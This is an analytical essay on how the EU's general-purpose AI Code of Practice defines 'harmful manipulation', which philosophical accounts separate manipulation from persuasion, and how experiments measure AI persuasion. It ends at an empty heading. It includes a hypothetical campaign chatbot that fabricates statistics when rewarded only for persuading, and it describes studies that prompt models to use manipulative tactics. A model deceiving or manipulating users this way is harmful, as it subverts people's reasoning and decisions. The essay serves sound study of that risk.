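# Persuasion and manipulation as a systemic risk of AI models: why the category is hard to define and measure

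## Where the risk category came from and what it covers

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI singles out in the most advanced AI models. The other three are attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over a model, and large-scale cyber-attacks. The Code is voluntary. The European Commission published it in July 2025 to give companies one way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, which came into force on 1 August 2024.

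The drafters added the risk to the Code in November 2024 under a wider name, "persuasion and manipulation". The original entry also covered disinformation, loss of trust in the media, and a loss of variety or detail in what people know. Over the next eight months, the drafters rewrote the entry three times and removed much of this. The remaining wording determines what a company now has to look for in its models.

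### Systemic risk in the AI Act

A general-purpose AI model, such as the large language model behind a chatbot, is one that can do many different tasks and that other companies can build into their own products. *European Artificial Intelligence Office published first Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* quotes a recital to the Act (one of the explanatory paragraphs before its binding articles) that bases the definition on generality and "the capability to competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks". Every provider of such a model has documentation and copyright duties. Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk.

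The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) first requires that the risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises whenever a developer releases a model more capable than any before it. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps). In the statement that opens the *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Future of Life Institute's online edition of the final text, the independent experts who led the drafting called the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the definition. They had assumed that the duties would bind only about 5 to 15 providers.

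The risk must also have a significant impact on the Union market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Because foreseeable effects count, a regulator does not have to wait for harm, such as a manipulated election, to occur. Finally, the effects must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which runs from the developer of the model, through the firms that build it into products, to the people who use them.

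If a developer released a model that changed voters' minds in conversation more often than any earlier model could, and several hundred firms put it into their apps, the risk would plausibly fit every element of the definition. Homogenisation, a fall in the variety of ideas, wording or opinions across a population, is a harder case. If hundreds of millions of people draft their letters and essays with the same assistant, their writing may converge even when the assistant is several generations old. The cause would then be the assistant's reach, so it would be hard to call the risk specific to the most advanced capabilities. One could answer that capability and reach grow together, because stronger models win more users and take over more tasks. The final Code gives this answer only limited support, since it lists specificity to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of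 systemic risk and growth with reach as only a "contributing" one.

### From six risks to four

The list of risks exists because the EU AI Act's legislators asked for one in *Recital 116*, under which codes of practice should help to establish a taxonomy of the systemic risks at Union level, including their sources. The AI Office, the Commission's body for general-purpose AI, appointed independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, to chair four working groups. The Commission released their first draft on 14 November 2024 (European Commission, *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, 2024). The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports 427 submissions to the initial consultation, 354 on the first draft and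 336 on the second.

In the first draft, the experts listed six types of systemic risk: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The entry on persuasion and manipulation covered the "facilitation" of both on a large scale. It also covered disinformation and misinformation on the same scale, and it mentioned "risks to democratic values and human rights". Its examples were election interference, loss of trust in the media, and "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". Oversimplification here means leaving out qualifications, uncertainty or detail that a correct account needs.

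That entry is ambiguous because the reference to danger to democratic values may apply to everything in it or only to the false information. If it applies only to the false information, large-scale persuasion was a systemic risk whatever its purpose, and an effective vaccination campaign would have counted as one. The experts also put persuasion, manipulation and deception on a separate list of dangerous model capabilities, so persuasion appeared both as a risk and as a source of risk.

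The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published on 19 December 2024, removed this duplication and renamed the entry "Large-scale, harmful manipulation". It kept persuasion as a capability through which manipulation might happen, and the experts explained that capabilities are "not risks in themselves". The draft kept election interference but no longer named disinformation, misinformation, trust in the media or homogenisation, although it did mention campaigns that lead to "harmful distortions of public discourse, knowledge and behaviour".

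The experts gave no reason for dropping homogenisation in their note on the changes, but the note refers to their criteria for choosing risks, which suggest a possible reason. Besides the elements of Article 3(65), they asked whether major international frameworks recognised a risk, whether a model provider could meaningfully assess it, and whether anyone had already shown that aspects of it could be assessed. They may have dropped homogenisation because it is hard to assess. A developer can test how one model behaves in conversation, but it is much less clear what test of a single model would reveal that a whole society's knowledge was becoming more uniform.

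The third draft, from March 2025, had only four selected risks, and the experts defined harmful manipulation in terms closer to a legal test. The version that the European Commission put out for comment described it as "the targeted distortion of the behaviour of persons". The distortion had to lead people to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and it had to cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm on a large scale. The definition did not cover beliefs alone, so a campaign that convinced half a country that an election was stolen would have counted only once people acted, or seemed likely to act, on the belief. The experts also tied the risk to the manipulative techniques that Article 5 of the Act prohibits. As a guide, the risk existed unless one could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that a model would enable an AI system to use them.

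This time the experts explained that they had shortened the list to concentrate on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. Other risks were serious, they wrote, but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws", including the General Data Protection Regulation and the Digital Services Act, which governs online platforms. The experts put risks to democratic processes and risks from false content on a second list, from which a provider might select further systemic risks.

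The final text of July 2025 kept the name "harmful manipulation" but changed the definition again. The category now covers the risk that a model will enable "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs". The targets must be either large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions, and the means may be persuasion, deception or messages tailored to the individual. The drafters emphasised multi-turn conversations and influence that people are unaware of or cannot reasonably detect.

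| Version | Name of the risk | Core of the definition | Examples or effects named |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Persuasion and manipulation | Facilitation of large-scale persuasion, manipulation, disinformation or misinformation | Election interference; loss of trust in the media; homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge |
| Second draft, December 2024 | Large-scale, harmful manipulation | Facilitation of large-scale manipulation that puts fundamental rights or democratic values at risk | Election interference; coordinated manipulation campaigns |
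| Third draft, March 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Targeted distortion of behaviour that changes a decision and causes, or probably will cause, significant large-scale harm | Manipulation of high-stakes decision-makers; large-scale fraud; exploitation of people based on protected characteristics |
| Final text, July 2025 | Harmful manipulation | Strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights; exploitation based on protected characteristics |

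So the last revision widened the definition of the risk in some respects. The drafters added beliefs, restored persuasion as a means, and removed the test of a changed decision, the requirement of significant harm and the link to Article 5. Harm remains in the heading and in a closing remark that such capabilities "could undermine democratic processes and fundamental rights". The glossary defines deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, but does not define persuasion, manipulation or distortion. Whether the definition covers a truthful campaign that uses a model to persuade millions of people therefore depends on the meaning of "distortion", which the drafters left to theories of manipulation.

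### Four things under one heading

The first draft grouped persuasion, manipulation, false information and changes in the stock of knowledge. They often occur together, as when a propagandist uses false stories to frighten voters, but each can also occur alone.

Persuasion is any attempt to use communication to change what a person believes or does. If a chatbot gives a hesitant parent accurate figures about measles and the parent then decides to vaccinate, the chatbot has persuaded the parent without manipulation or false statements. This is rational persuasion because the parent can inspect the reasons and reject them.

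Manipulation bypasses or weakens a person's reasoning, though philosophers dispute the exact definition. Much of it works through communication and so counts as persuasion in the broad sense above, but not all of it does. For example, a shopping assistant might list a sponsor's product first and a cheaper equivalent twenty items further down because its designers know that tired shoppers stop reading. Each entry is true, and the assistant never argues for anything.

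Information can be false without anyone trying to influence people. A model that gives the wrong opening year for a bridge has produced misinformation, even though nobody wanted the user to believe that year. Disinformation is narrower because someone must intend to deceive.

A model can change the stock of knowledge without trying to persuade anyone or saying anything untrue. Suppose a million pupils ask the same model why the First World War began, and each gets a correct summary with the same four causes in the same order. Fewer explanations then circulate among them than if they had read different books. If the summary also leaves out what historians still dispute, it oversimplifies as well. An examiner who read any one of these conversations would find little to object to, and would have to compare many of them to see the homogenisation.

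Evidence about one of the four is therefore of little use for judging the rest. An experiment in which a chatbot changes people's minds is evidence of persuasion, but it doesn't show whether the chatbot manipulated anyone. Counting factual errors would miss both the shopping assistant and the history summaries.

### The dispute over the wording

During the drafting, some critics thought the category was too vague to assess, while others thought the drafters were removing too much from the list.

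Hugging Face, which runs a large platform for sharing AI models, made the first complaint about the November draft. Its *EU AI Act* (2024), a summary of its comments, called large-scale persuasion and manipulation "too context-dependent to be meaningfully evaluated or mitigated at the model level". The same text can persuade one audience but not another, and its effect also depends on who sends it, through what channel, and how much readers trust the sender. A developer who tests a model before release knows few of these things. Hugging Face also objected that the drafters had favoured risks that a few large developers already covered in their own safety frameworks over likelier harms from careless deployment. It wanted a different list that could include misinformation campaigns that exploit leaked personal data. Hugging Face still thought poorly of the category by the third draft, when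 it described cyber offence as "by far the most concrete" of the four selected risks.

The final text partly answers the serious objection about context. In it, signatories recognise that they should consider, as far as is reasonably foreseeable, the software that others may build the model into, and they commit to monitoring the model's effects after release. Neither step gives the developer control over a political campaign that uses its model through another company's product. The drafters had partly conceded this in December 2024, when they wrote that a provider might be able to assess some risks but not reduce them.

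MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* raised a related objection, that the second draft left providers "significant margin" to judge whether the bar for election manipulation had been reached. It also called it risky to handle so critical an issue through a code of practice. The third draft's guide would have reduced that margin by requiring providers to rule out prohibited techniques. The final definition has no such guide, and its drafters did not say how large a "large population" is or what baseline to use in judging whether a model "significantly" enhances a capability.

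Opposition to the narrowing came mainly from civil society, in March 2025. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital-rights organisation CDT objected that the selected list no longer contained risks to fundamental rights that the Act gives as examples. CDT was more concerned about discrimination and privacy than manipulation. The human-rights organisation WITNESS (2025) argued that such risks "must not be optional" and gave harmful manipulation as an example, including by a model that nobody designed to manipulate.

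A joint letter from civil-society groups, published by CDT (2025), disputed one of the drafters' reasons, arguing that the Act obliges providers to assess and mitigate all systemic risks, whatever duties other laws place on other parties. This argument is strong for persuasion, because the Digital Services Act can address a false story that spreads on a social network but is less help when a person changes their mind in a private conversation with a chatbot, where there may be no social network between the model and the user. The letter's argument does not overcome the drafters' other reason, that a systemic risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, because that requirement comes straight from Article 3(65). A risk that older models pose to the same degree is hard to fit into the definition, however serious it may be.

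### The legal position since August 2026

The Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026, so the wording now affects enforcement as well as companies' planning. A provider that has not signed the Code has the same duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

The four things in the first draft now have different standing for signatories. Signatories must treat harmful manipulation, including by persuasion, as a specified systemic risk, analyse it for their models and set measurable risk tiers for it. When they search for further risks, they must draw on examples that include false content and harm to democratic processes. They must describe that search to the AI Office, but may conclude that no systemic risk arises. The final list of risks does not name homogenisation,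 oversimplification or loss of trust in the media, though a provider could still identify any of these as a risk to society as a whole.

Signatories have agreed to interpret the list in light of the Act's definition of systemic risk, in Article 3(65), where the list's meaning is in doubt, according to the recitals in the Future of Life Institute edition. So if the Commission told a provider that it should have assessed the homogenisation of knowledge, they would argue about whether that risk meets the Act's definition, and especially about whether it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

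## What separates manipulation from persuasion

The final Code of Practice uses "strategic distortion" to identify harmful manipulation but doesn't define distortion, so anyone applying it needs another account of when influence becomes manipulation. Philosophers usually place manipulation between rational persuasion, which offers a person reasons to weigh, and coercion, which forces a choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, nagging, exaggeration and making someone doubt her own judgement among the tactics that fall between the two.

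Some influence in the middle ground is not manipulation. A candidate's good suit gives a job interviewer almost no evidence of what he is like on other days, and a gruesome photograph of a car crash may teach drivers nothing new about texting at the wheel. Neither works mainly by giving reasons, but few people would call either manipulative. Philosophers have tried to separate such cases from manipulative ones, such as guilt trips, by asking whether the influence is hidden, what state of mind it produces, what the influencer cares about, and whether it harms the target's interests.

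### Hidden influence

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) defines manipulation as covert influence on another person's decision-making. The target is unaware of the influence, or cannot easily become aware of it because the influencer has undermined assumptions that people normally rely on. The paper's main example is a manager at a car dealership who wants her sales staff to work late. She persuades them if she argues that summer evenings bring in more customers, or if she offers overtime pay. She coerces them if she leaves them no acceptable alternative, for example by threatening to fire them. In both cases, they understand how she is influencing them. She manipulates them if she threatens to fire them without having the authority to do so, because they then misunderstand how she is influencing them.

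Susser and his co-authors think that you are manipulated when someone secretly steers your decision, whether or not the decision is bad for you. Suppose you love martinis but ought not to drink, and your friends parade martinis in front of you until you give in. You have decided badly, but you knew what they were doing and could take it into account. Now suppose that other friends hear you plan to spend the evening drinking, and they share articles about the calories in alcohol where you are likely to see them. You stay sober, which you agree is better for you. Susser and his co-authors think that only the second group manipulated you, because you didn't know they had influenced your decision. Their account explains why people feel played when they discover such a scheme, and how someone can manipulate with the truth.

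The best-known counterexample comes from the philosopher Anne Barnhill's *You're Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, in which a father wants his daughter to cancel a holiday and tells her all weekend that her parents will be sick with fear. She may know what he is doing, but she feels guilty and cancels anyway. Susser and colleagues reply that such cases resemble the parade of martinis. If the daughter cannot resist, her father has coerced her, and if she can, she has only acted on a bad reason. The reply is consistent, but it means that open guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are never manipulation, even though they are among the most common things people call manipulation.

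In *(Online) Manipulation*, the philosopher Michael Klenk objects to the view that manipulation must be successfully hidden. On that view, a salesman's trick stops being manipulation when the customer sees through it, although the salesman has done exactly the same thing. Governments might then try to make customers more alert instead of restraining salesmen. Susser and colleagues can partly answer this objection because they also define manipulative *practices*, which are strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. One can judge the salesman's practice without knowing whether a particular customer noticed it.

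The disagreement over whether manipulation has to be hidden affects what a warning label can achieve. If it does have to be hidden, a chatbot that announces its purpose has mostly avoided manipulation. But if open guilt trips also count, the announcement does little for a lonely user when the chatbot makes them feel guilty for disagreeing with it.

### Faulty states of mind

In a 1996 paper, the philosopher Robert Noggle proposed that a manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. Beliefs should be true, emotions should fit the situation, and attention should go to whatever matters for the choice. Iago manipulates Othello by giving him false beliefs and unjustified jealousy. The ideals are the ones the influencer thinks apply to the target, so passing on an honest mistake is not manipulation.

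Noggle's definition therefore counts only some emotional appeals as manipulation. In one of his examples, a speaker describes starving children vividly so that a listener will give their suffering its proper weight. The speaker offers no argument, but he isn't manipulating the listener, because he is encouraging what he believes is the right response. The father in Barnhill's example manipulates his daughter if he thinks the guilt he causes is excessive. In a later version, which Klenk quotes, the father sincerely believes that she ought to feel extremely guilty. On Noggle's definition, he then does not manipulate her, although her experience is the same.

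Pressure is a more general difficulty for the view that manipulation works by inducing false beliefs or inappropriate emotions. A teenager who nags for a new phone may wear his parents down without inducing either. Noggle himself accepted in *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation* (2020) that trickery and pressure each cover only some of the clear cases. By 2025 he had proposed that both work by inducing a mistake, which in cases of pressure is acting against one's better judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether this will convince people. A parent could calmly decide that a quiet evening is worth the price of a phone, and would then give in to pressure without making that mistake.

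### Indifference to reasons

Klenk thinks whether influence is manipulative depends on how the influencer chose the method. He defines manipulation as trying to make someone do, think or feel something by a certain method, without caring whether the method reveals to them any reasons there may be for doing so. The influence may be open or hidden, and it may leave the target with true or false beliefs. For example, a meditation app's reminders are manipulative if the designers wanted users to spend more time in the app and would have sent anything that achieved this, but not if the designers chose the reminders because they show users a reason to meditate.

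This account fits software that companies tune by trial and error. A firm may test a hundred messages and keep the one that sells most, without anyone asking why it works or wanting customers to believe anything false. The account also fits Klenk's example, in *Rethinking Manipulation*, of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to. They may not want anyone to believe a falsehood, but they don't choose the story for the reasons it reveals. Klenk now prefers the name "indifference" to his earlier "carelessness", which wrongly suggested that manipulators are lazy, when many plan carefully.

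The obvious objection is that the definition covers too much. It could include a mother who turns putting on a coat into a race just to get her small son out of the house, and most shops, which arrange their windows to sell things rather than to help passers-by reason. Klenk accepts that many economic exchanges would count, and that parents often manipulate young children permissibly, because he does not treat manipulation as wrong in itself. His position is coherent, but a regulator who adopted it would need a second test to identify the harmful cases, and most of the disagreement would then be about that test.

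### The target's interests

Barnhill builds on Noggle's account but adds self-interest. In a 2014 definition quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she describes manipulation as direct influence that makes a person's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that typically go against the person's self-interest or are likely to in the present context.

Barnhill added the condition about self-interest to exclude cases where someone merely appeals to a selfish motive. In a fictional example from her earlier draft, an adviser tells a president that invading a country will help him win re-election. A president who invades for that reason falls well short of any ideal, but Barnhill thinks the adviser has only given him information and advice. A guilt trip is different because excessive guilt usually makes people sacrifice their own interests.

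Manipulation does not always harm its target, as another of Barnhill's examples shows. A patient who refuses his heart medicine takes it after a nurse asks flirtatiously whether he is going to make her beg. She has manipulated him, and it may save his life. Barnhill's definition includes the word "typically" to cover such cases, since responding to flirtation is not generally a good way to make decisions, even if it works out well this time. The friends who shared the articles on alcohol are a harder case for her definition. They moved the drinker towards a better decision by drawing his attention to relevant facts, so by her definition they did not manipulate him, but Susser and his co-authors treat this as a central case of manipulation.

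### Definitions for testing and regulating AI

A developer needs a definition that it can apply to a model before release. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind paper by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), takes its definition from a 2024 framework by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues. The paper treats manipulation as persuasion in which the influencer deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a cognitive bias or misrepresenting information. Rational persuasion has transparent goals and relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. The paper cites Susser, Noggle and Klenk in support, and so combines accounts that disagree about particular cases.

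They also separate process harm from outcome harm. Process harm is the wrong done by subverting someone's reasoning, and by their definition manipulation always involves it. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests. If an insurance chatbot invents a deadline to rush its customers, a customer who ignores it suffers only process harm, while one who buys a useless policy because of it suffers both.

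Distinguishing process harm from outcome harm lets a developer object to a model's behaviour before it has led to a bad outcome. Akbulut and colleagues estimate process harm from how often a model uses manipulative tactics, and outcome harm from changes in people's beliefs and behaviour. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy, because a participant may have responded to the good arguments in a conversation and not to the manipulative tactics.

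Article 5 of the AI Act, which prohibits certain AI practices outright, sets a much higher bar. Its ban on manipulation applies to systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the objective or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and that decision must cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to them or others. A separate ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or social or economic situation, and it also requires significant harm.

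Process harm alone is never enough to breach Article 5. This makes a breach hard to demonstrate in experiments, because researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm. Akbulut and colleagues measure smaller effects for that reason, and because harms that are slight for each person may add up across a society. Their results can show that a model changes decisions, but a regulator would still have to infer the harm.

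Shanghai AI Laboratory's risk report on frontier models uses a far looser criterion. It counts a significant shift in opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", so a sound argument and a lie score the same if they shift opinion by the same amount.

### Three chatbots and a ban on stoves

Suppose a city is about to vote on banning wood-burning stoves, and a campaign group runs a chatbot that supports the ban. This chatbot, which we can call the open advocate, tells every user that the group runs it and that it will argue for one side. It then gives many accurate facts about smoke and lung disease but leaves out the cost of replacing a stove.

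The fabricating advocate is the same chatbot after the campaigners tell it to make up figures where the real ones are unimpressive. The slanted summary comes from an ordinary search assistant unconnected to the campaign. The summary looks neutral, but it puts the case for the ban first and gives it more space because of an accident in the model's training that nobody noticed.

| Definition | Open advocate | Fabricating advocate | Slanted summary |
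|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | No, because users know its purpose | Yes, if the figures affect decisions | No, because nobody meant to hide anything |
| Faulty state of mind (Noggle, 1996) | Only if the campaigners want users to overlook facts that they themselves think important | Yes, even if the attempt fails | No, because nobody attempted it |
| Indifference to reasons | Only if the campaigners did not care whether the facts gave users reasons | Yes | No, because nobody aimed at the effect |
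| Target's interests (Barnhill, 2014) | Only if the omissions distort users' judgement in a way that tends to cost them | Probably | Possibly, because the definition does not mention intention |
| Google DeepMind | Probably not, because the goal is open and the facts are accurate | Yes, even if nobody believes the figures | No, because nobody did it deliberately |
| Article 5 of the AI Act | No | Only if the figures change decisions and significant harm is likely | Very unlikely |
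| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Yes, if opinion shifts enough | Yes, if opinion shifts enough | Yes, if opinion shifts enough |

The philosophical accounts come closest to agreement on the advocate who invents a statistic, though Barnhill may be an exception, since she wrote in her draft that simply lying to someone is not manipulation. The legal answer is less certain. A resident who votes for the ban because of the invented statistic has been deceived, but it would be hard to show that the vote caused significant harm.

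Most of the disagreement is over the open advocate, which is awkward because many experiments on AI persuasion study chatbots that argue one side with a large number of facts. Under the Shanghai criterion, such a chatbot manipulates whenever it is effective enough. For Susser and his co-authors, it doesn't manipulate at all, however many votes it changes. On Klenk's view, the answer depends on why the campaigners chose those facts. It isn't manipulative if they picked the figures on lung disease because they thought residents should know them, but it may be if they tested five hundred facts and kept whichever changed the most minds, even though the user reads the same words.

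Under nearly every definition, the slanted summary does not count as manipulation, even though a widely used search assistant could easily reach more voters than the campaign does. If the slant misleads those voters, it is still a problem, but one of accuracy or homogenisation.

### Whether a model can intend to manipulate

If manipulation requires intent, the slanted summary does not count, because nobody intended the slant. But suppose the campaigners tell their chatbot only to be as convincing as possible, and it starts inventing figures. They did not ask for falsehoods and may not know about them. We would then have to attribute the intent to the model or conclude that there was no manipulation.

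The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several responses to this problem. One could drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and accept that no manipulation took place. Some philosophers think that technology manipulates only in a looser sense, or that its influence is merely "manipulation-like". One could also hold the designers responsible if they took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This last option seems to fit the campaigners best, because they should have foreseen that a system rewarded only for winning arguments might cheat.

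Human cases also suggest that manipulation does not require a conscious plan to mislead. The philosopher Marcia Baron argues that wanting someone to do something and being reckless about how one gets them to do it can be enough. Kate Manne describes a woman whose extravagant gifts to neglectful relatives make them feel guilty, though she does not consciously intend this. Small children manipulate their parents long before they can form the intentions that some theories require.

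Klenk raises the opposite possibility, that machines may be unable to influence people without manipulating them. A machine cannot aim to reveal a reason if it cannot grasp what a reason is. To support this, he cited a 2018 book which claimed that most AI systems do not understand even causality. Current language models can give reasons for and against a choice, which weakens that support but does not settle whether they aim at anything. If Klenk's suspicion were right, every persuasive chatbot would be manipulative, and the word "manipulative" would no longer distinguish bad ones from good ones.

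Legal rules and experiments can both partly avoid the question of intent. Article 5 of the EU AI Act covers techniques with the objective *or the effect* of distorting behaviour, and a recital adds that the significant harm need not be intended. But the Act also uses the phrase "purposefully manipulative", and it is unclear what that means when a model came up with the technique. Akbulut and colleagues compare a model told to use manipulative tactics with one given only a covert goal. The comparison shows how a model behaves under different instructions, which is useful to know whether or not the model has intentions.

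### Who decides what is in a person's interest

A definition of manipulation that refers to the target's interests needs a rule for who judges those interests. Suppose a chatbot tries to influence how a resident with asthma and a small income votes on a ban on polluting heaters. The ban might help her breathe but leave her unable to afford new heating. If we go by her opinion before the conversation, any change of mind looks like a loss. If we go by her opinion afterwards, the most successful manipulation will look harmless, because she will approve of the result. She may also be voting for what she thinks is fair to her neighbours, in which case her self-interest is the wrong measure.

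Outcome harm has the same difficulty, since a change of belief is harmful only if it is against the person's interests. The Google DeepMind experiments measured changes in belief and behaviour, which are only a proxy for harm. This simplification is reasonable in a laboratory but would be dangerous as a rule for politics, where an official would have to decide which opinions are good for citizens to hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people can use the idea that manipulation undermines autonomy to undermine the autonomy of others, especially those outside the elite. Anyone who dislikes how people voted can call them victims of manipulation.

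Process-based definitions largely avoid this problem, because one can object to an invented statistic without knowing how the resident ought to vote. But they need a standard for good reasoning instead, which is hardest to supply when every statement is true.

### When a selection of true facts misleads

Even accurate information steers people. A label that lists calories and salt draws a shopper's attention to health and away from taste. Some evidence suggests that patients are more likely to choose an operation if they hear that 90% survive it than if they hear that 10% die. A chatbot asked about stoves cannot tell the user everything about them, so it has to choose what to leave out and what to put first.

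Deliberate framing can be manipulative, although some defenders of nudges (small changes to how people encounter a choice) conclude that it isn't, since some framing is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a crowded underground train, where passengers cannot help bumping into each other, but a job applicant who uses the crush to push a rival out of the door is still to blame. Similarly, the campaigners cannot excuse leaving out the cost of a new stove by saying that every answer leaves something out.

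A one-sided case is not always manipulative. People expect a barrister to argue for her client, and they can allow for it. Whether a one-sided case is manipulative seems to depend mostly on whether users know they are hearing one side and whether the missing facts would have changed their conclusion. Researchers could test both by asking participants what they thought the chatbot was doing, then giving them the missing facts and seeing who returns to their earlier view. The results would still need interpreting, because someone has to choose which missing facts are relevant.

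Akbulut and colleagues did not design the Google DeepMind study to isolate the effect of one-sidedness. The control group's cards also favoured one option, so comparing the groups does not measure that effect.

### Clear cases without a clear border

Manipulation is a vague concept but still a usable one. Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that no single feature, such as deception or pressure, is either necessary or sufficient for it. Shlomo Cohen (2025) thinks that influences lie on a continuum from plain manipulation to plainly innocent influence, with no sharp line between them. Such a concept can still have clear cases. Almost any account of manipulation will cover a chatbot that fabricates medical evidence to sell a drug, and none should cover one that gives a patient accurate survival rates and answers her questions.

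The legal scholar Cass Sunstein doubts that a precise definition can capture the everyday concept of manipulation, but he proposes a legal right against certain forms of it and thinks an approximate definition is enough for that purpose. Barnhill similarly thinks that in applied ethics, agreeing on a definition often matters less than identifying what people object to in an influence and asking whether it is a problem. A regulator could follow this advice by listing practices such as inventing evidence, hiding who is behind a message, or exploiting a known addiction.

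Such a list would cover the fabricating advocate but not the open one. That may satisfy someone worried about deception, but not someone worried that whoever owns the most persuasive model could win most of the arguments, even using only true facts. The second worry is about unequal power to persuade, and a better definition of manipulation would not remove it.

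## How experiments measure a change of mind

Researchers usually measure how persuasive a model is by asking people to rate how much they agree with a political statement, letting some of them talk to a chatbot that argues for one side, and then asking everyone to rate the statement again. A ten-point change can mean different things depending on who took part, what they discussed and what the researchers compared them with.

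### Two ratings and a control group

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot can win support for a ban on wood-burning stoves. They ask 1,000 people to rate their support for the ban from 0 to 100, then randomly assign each person to one of two groups. The treatment group discusses the ban with the chatbot for ten minutes. The control group talks to a chatbot about something unrelated, or has no conversation. Everyone then rates their support again.

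If the treatment group's average rises from 40 to 52 and the control group's from 41 to 42, the effect is the treatment group's change minus the control group's change:

effect = (52 − 40) − (42 − 41) = 11 points

The control group shows how far ratings would have moved anyway, for instance because people think harder about a question when they see it again. Random assignment means the groups initially differ only by chance. If people could choose whether to talk to the chatbot, those who did might be more open to changing their minds, and a larger shift in their ratings could reflect that openness rather than the chatbot's skill.

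Because the groups start out alike on average, researchers can also compare just the final ratings, which gives 10 points here. This result is one point lower because the groups' starting ratings happened to differ by one point. Many studies correct for such chance differences with a regression that predicts the final rating from the person's group and starting rating.

The effect is an average, so an effect of 11 points could mean that everyone moved by 11 points, or that one person in five moved by 55 and the rest did not move.

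### Three elections

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) applied a version of this design to real elections. The researchers recruited 2,306 people before the 2024 US presidential election, 1,530 before the 2025 Canadian federal election and 2,118 before the 2025 Polish presidential election. Participants placed themselves on a scale from 0 (strongly for one leading candidate) to 100 (strongly for the other). They then chose the policy issue that mattered most to them and wrote about it, although half the Americans chose a personal quality such as integrity instead. In the standard version, the researchers passed these answers to an AI model, which argued for one of the two candidates. The Americans had three rounds of conversation, lasting about eight minutes.

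The model supported a randomly chosen candidate. In Canada and Poland, its standard instructions were to be "subtle, positive, respectful, and fact-based", acknowledge the person's views and answer their objections.

After the conversation, Americans who had talked to the pro-Trump model were 2.9 points closer to Trump than those who had talked to the pro-Harris model. Under the standard instructions, the gap was 10.0 points in Canada and 9.9 in Poland. The American effect may have been smaller partly because most voters already had firm opinions about Trump.

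These figures are gaps between two groups that the models tried to persuade in opposite directions, and the election experiments had no neutral group. In Canada, people moved about 4.6 points towards Mark Carney or 5.2 towards Pierre Poilievre, depending on which candidate the model supported. In Poland, they moved about 5.2 points towards either candidate. The Canadian result comparable to the 11 points in the stove example is therefore about 5 points, not the full gap of about 10.

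Even the 5 points are only a before-and-after change, which can mislead without a control group. For example, Carney supporters who had said they were 100% certain to vote gave answers 1.2 points lower, on average, after talking to the model that supported him. This is probably because someone who starts at 100 can only stay there or go down, not because the model put them off. Lin and colleagues explain similar falls in Poland this way.

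The researchers found larger effects in a separate experiment on a Massachusetts ballot question about legalising psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme views, those who heard the case for legalisation ended up 22.7 points more favourable than those who heard the case against. For people with extreme views, the researchers used a control group whose chatbot argued that cats are better than dogs. Compared with that group, strong opponents of legalisation moved 14.8 points towards it, and strong supporters moved 5.6 points away from it. But each group had only about 50 opponents, and the 95% confidence interval for their shift (the range of values reasonably compatible with the data) ran from 6 to almost 24 points.

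More than a month later, 84% of the American participants answered the questions again. Lin and colleagues estimated that participants had kept about a third of their immediate change. The estimate fell to a quarter when they assumed that no change remained in those who didn't come back. When they compared the two groups directly, the remaining gap was 26% of the original, but the sample was too small to distinguish it from zero.

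The estimate of a third is less certain than the immediate effect, because it rests on a correlation between people's early and later changes rather than on random assignment. Some participants may have changed their minds just from having to write down their reasons, and that change would count too. Lin and colleagues consider other causes very unlikely, since only the short conversation separated the first two ratings.

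### No single score for a model

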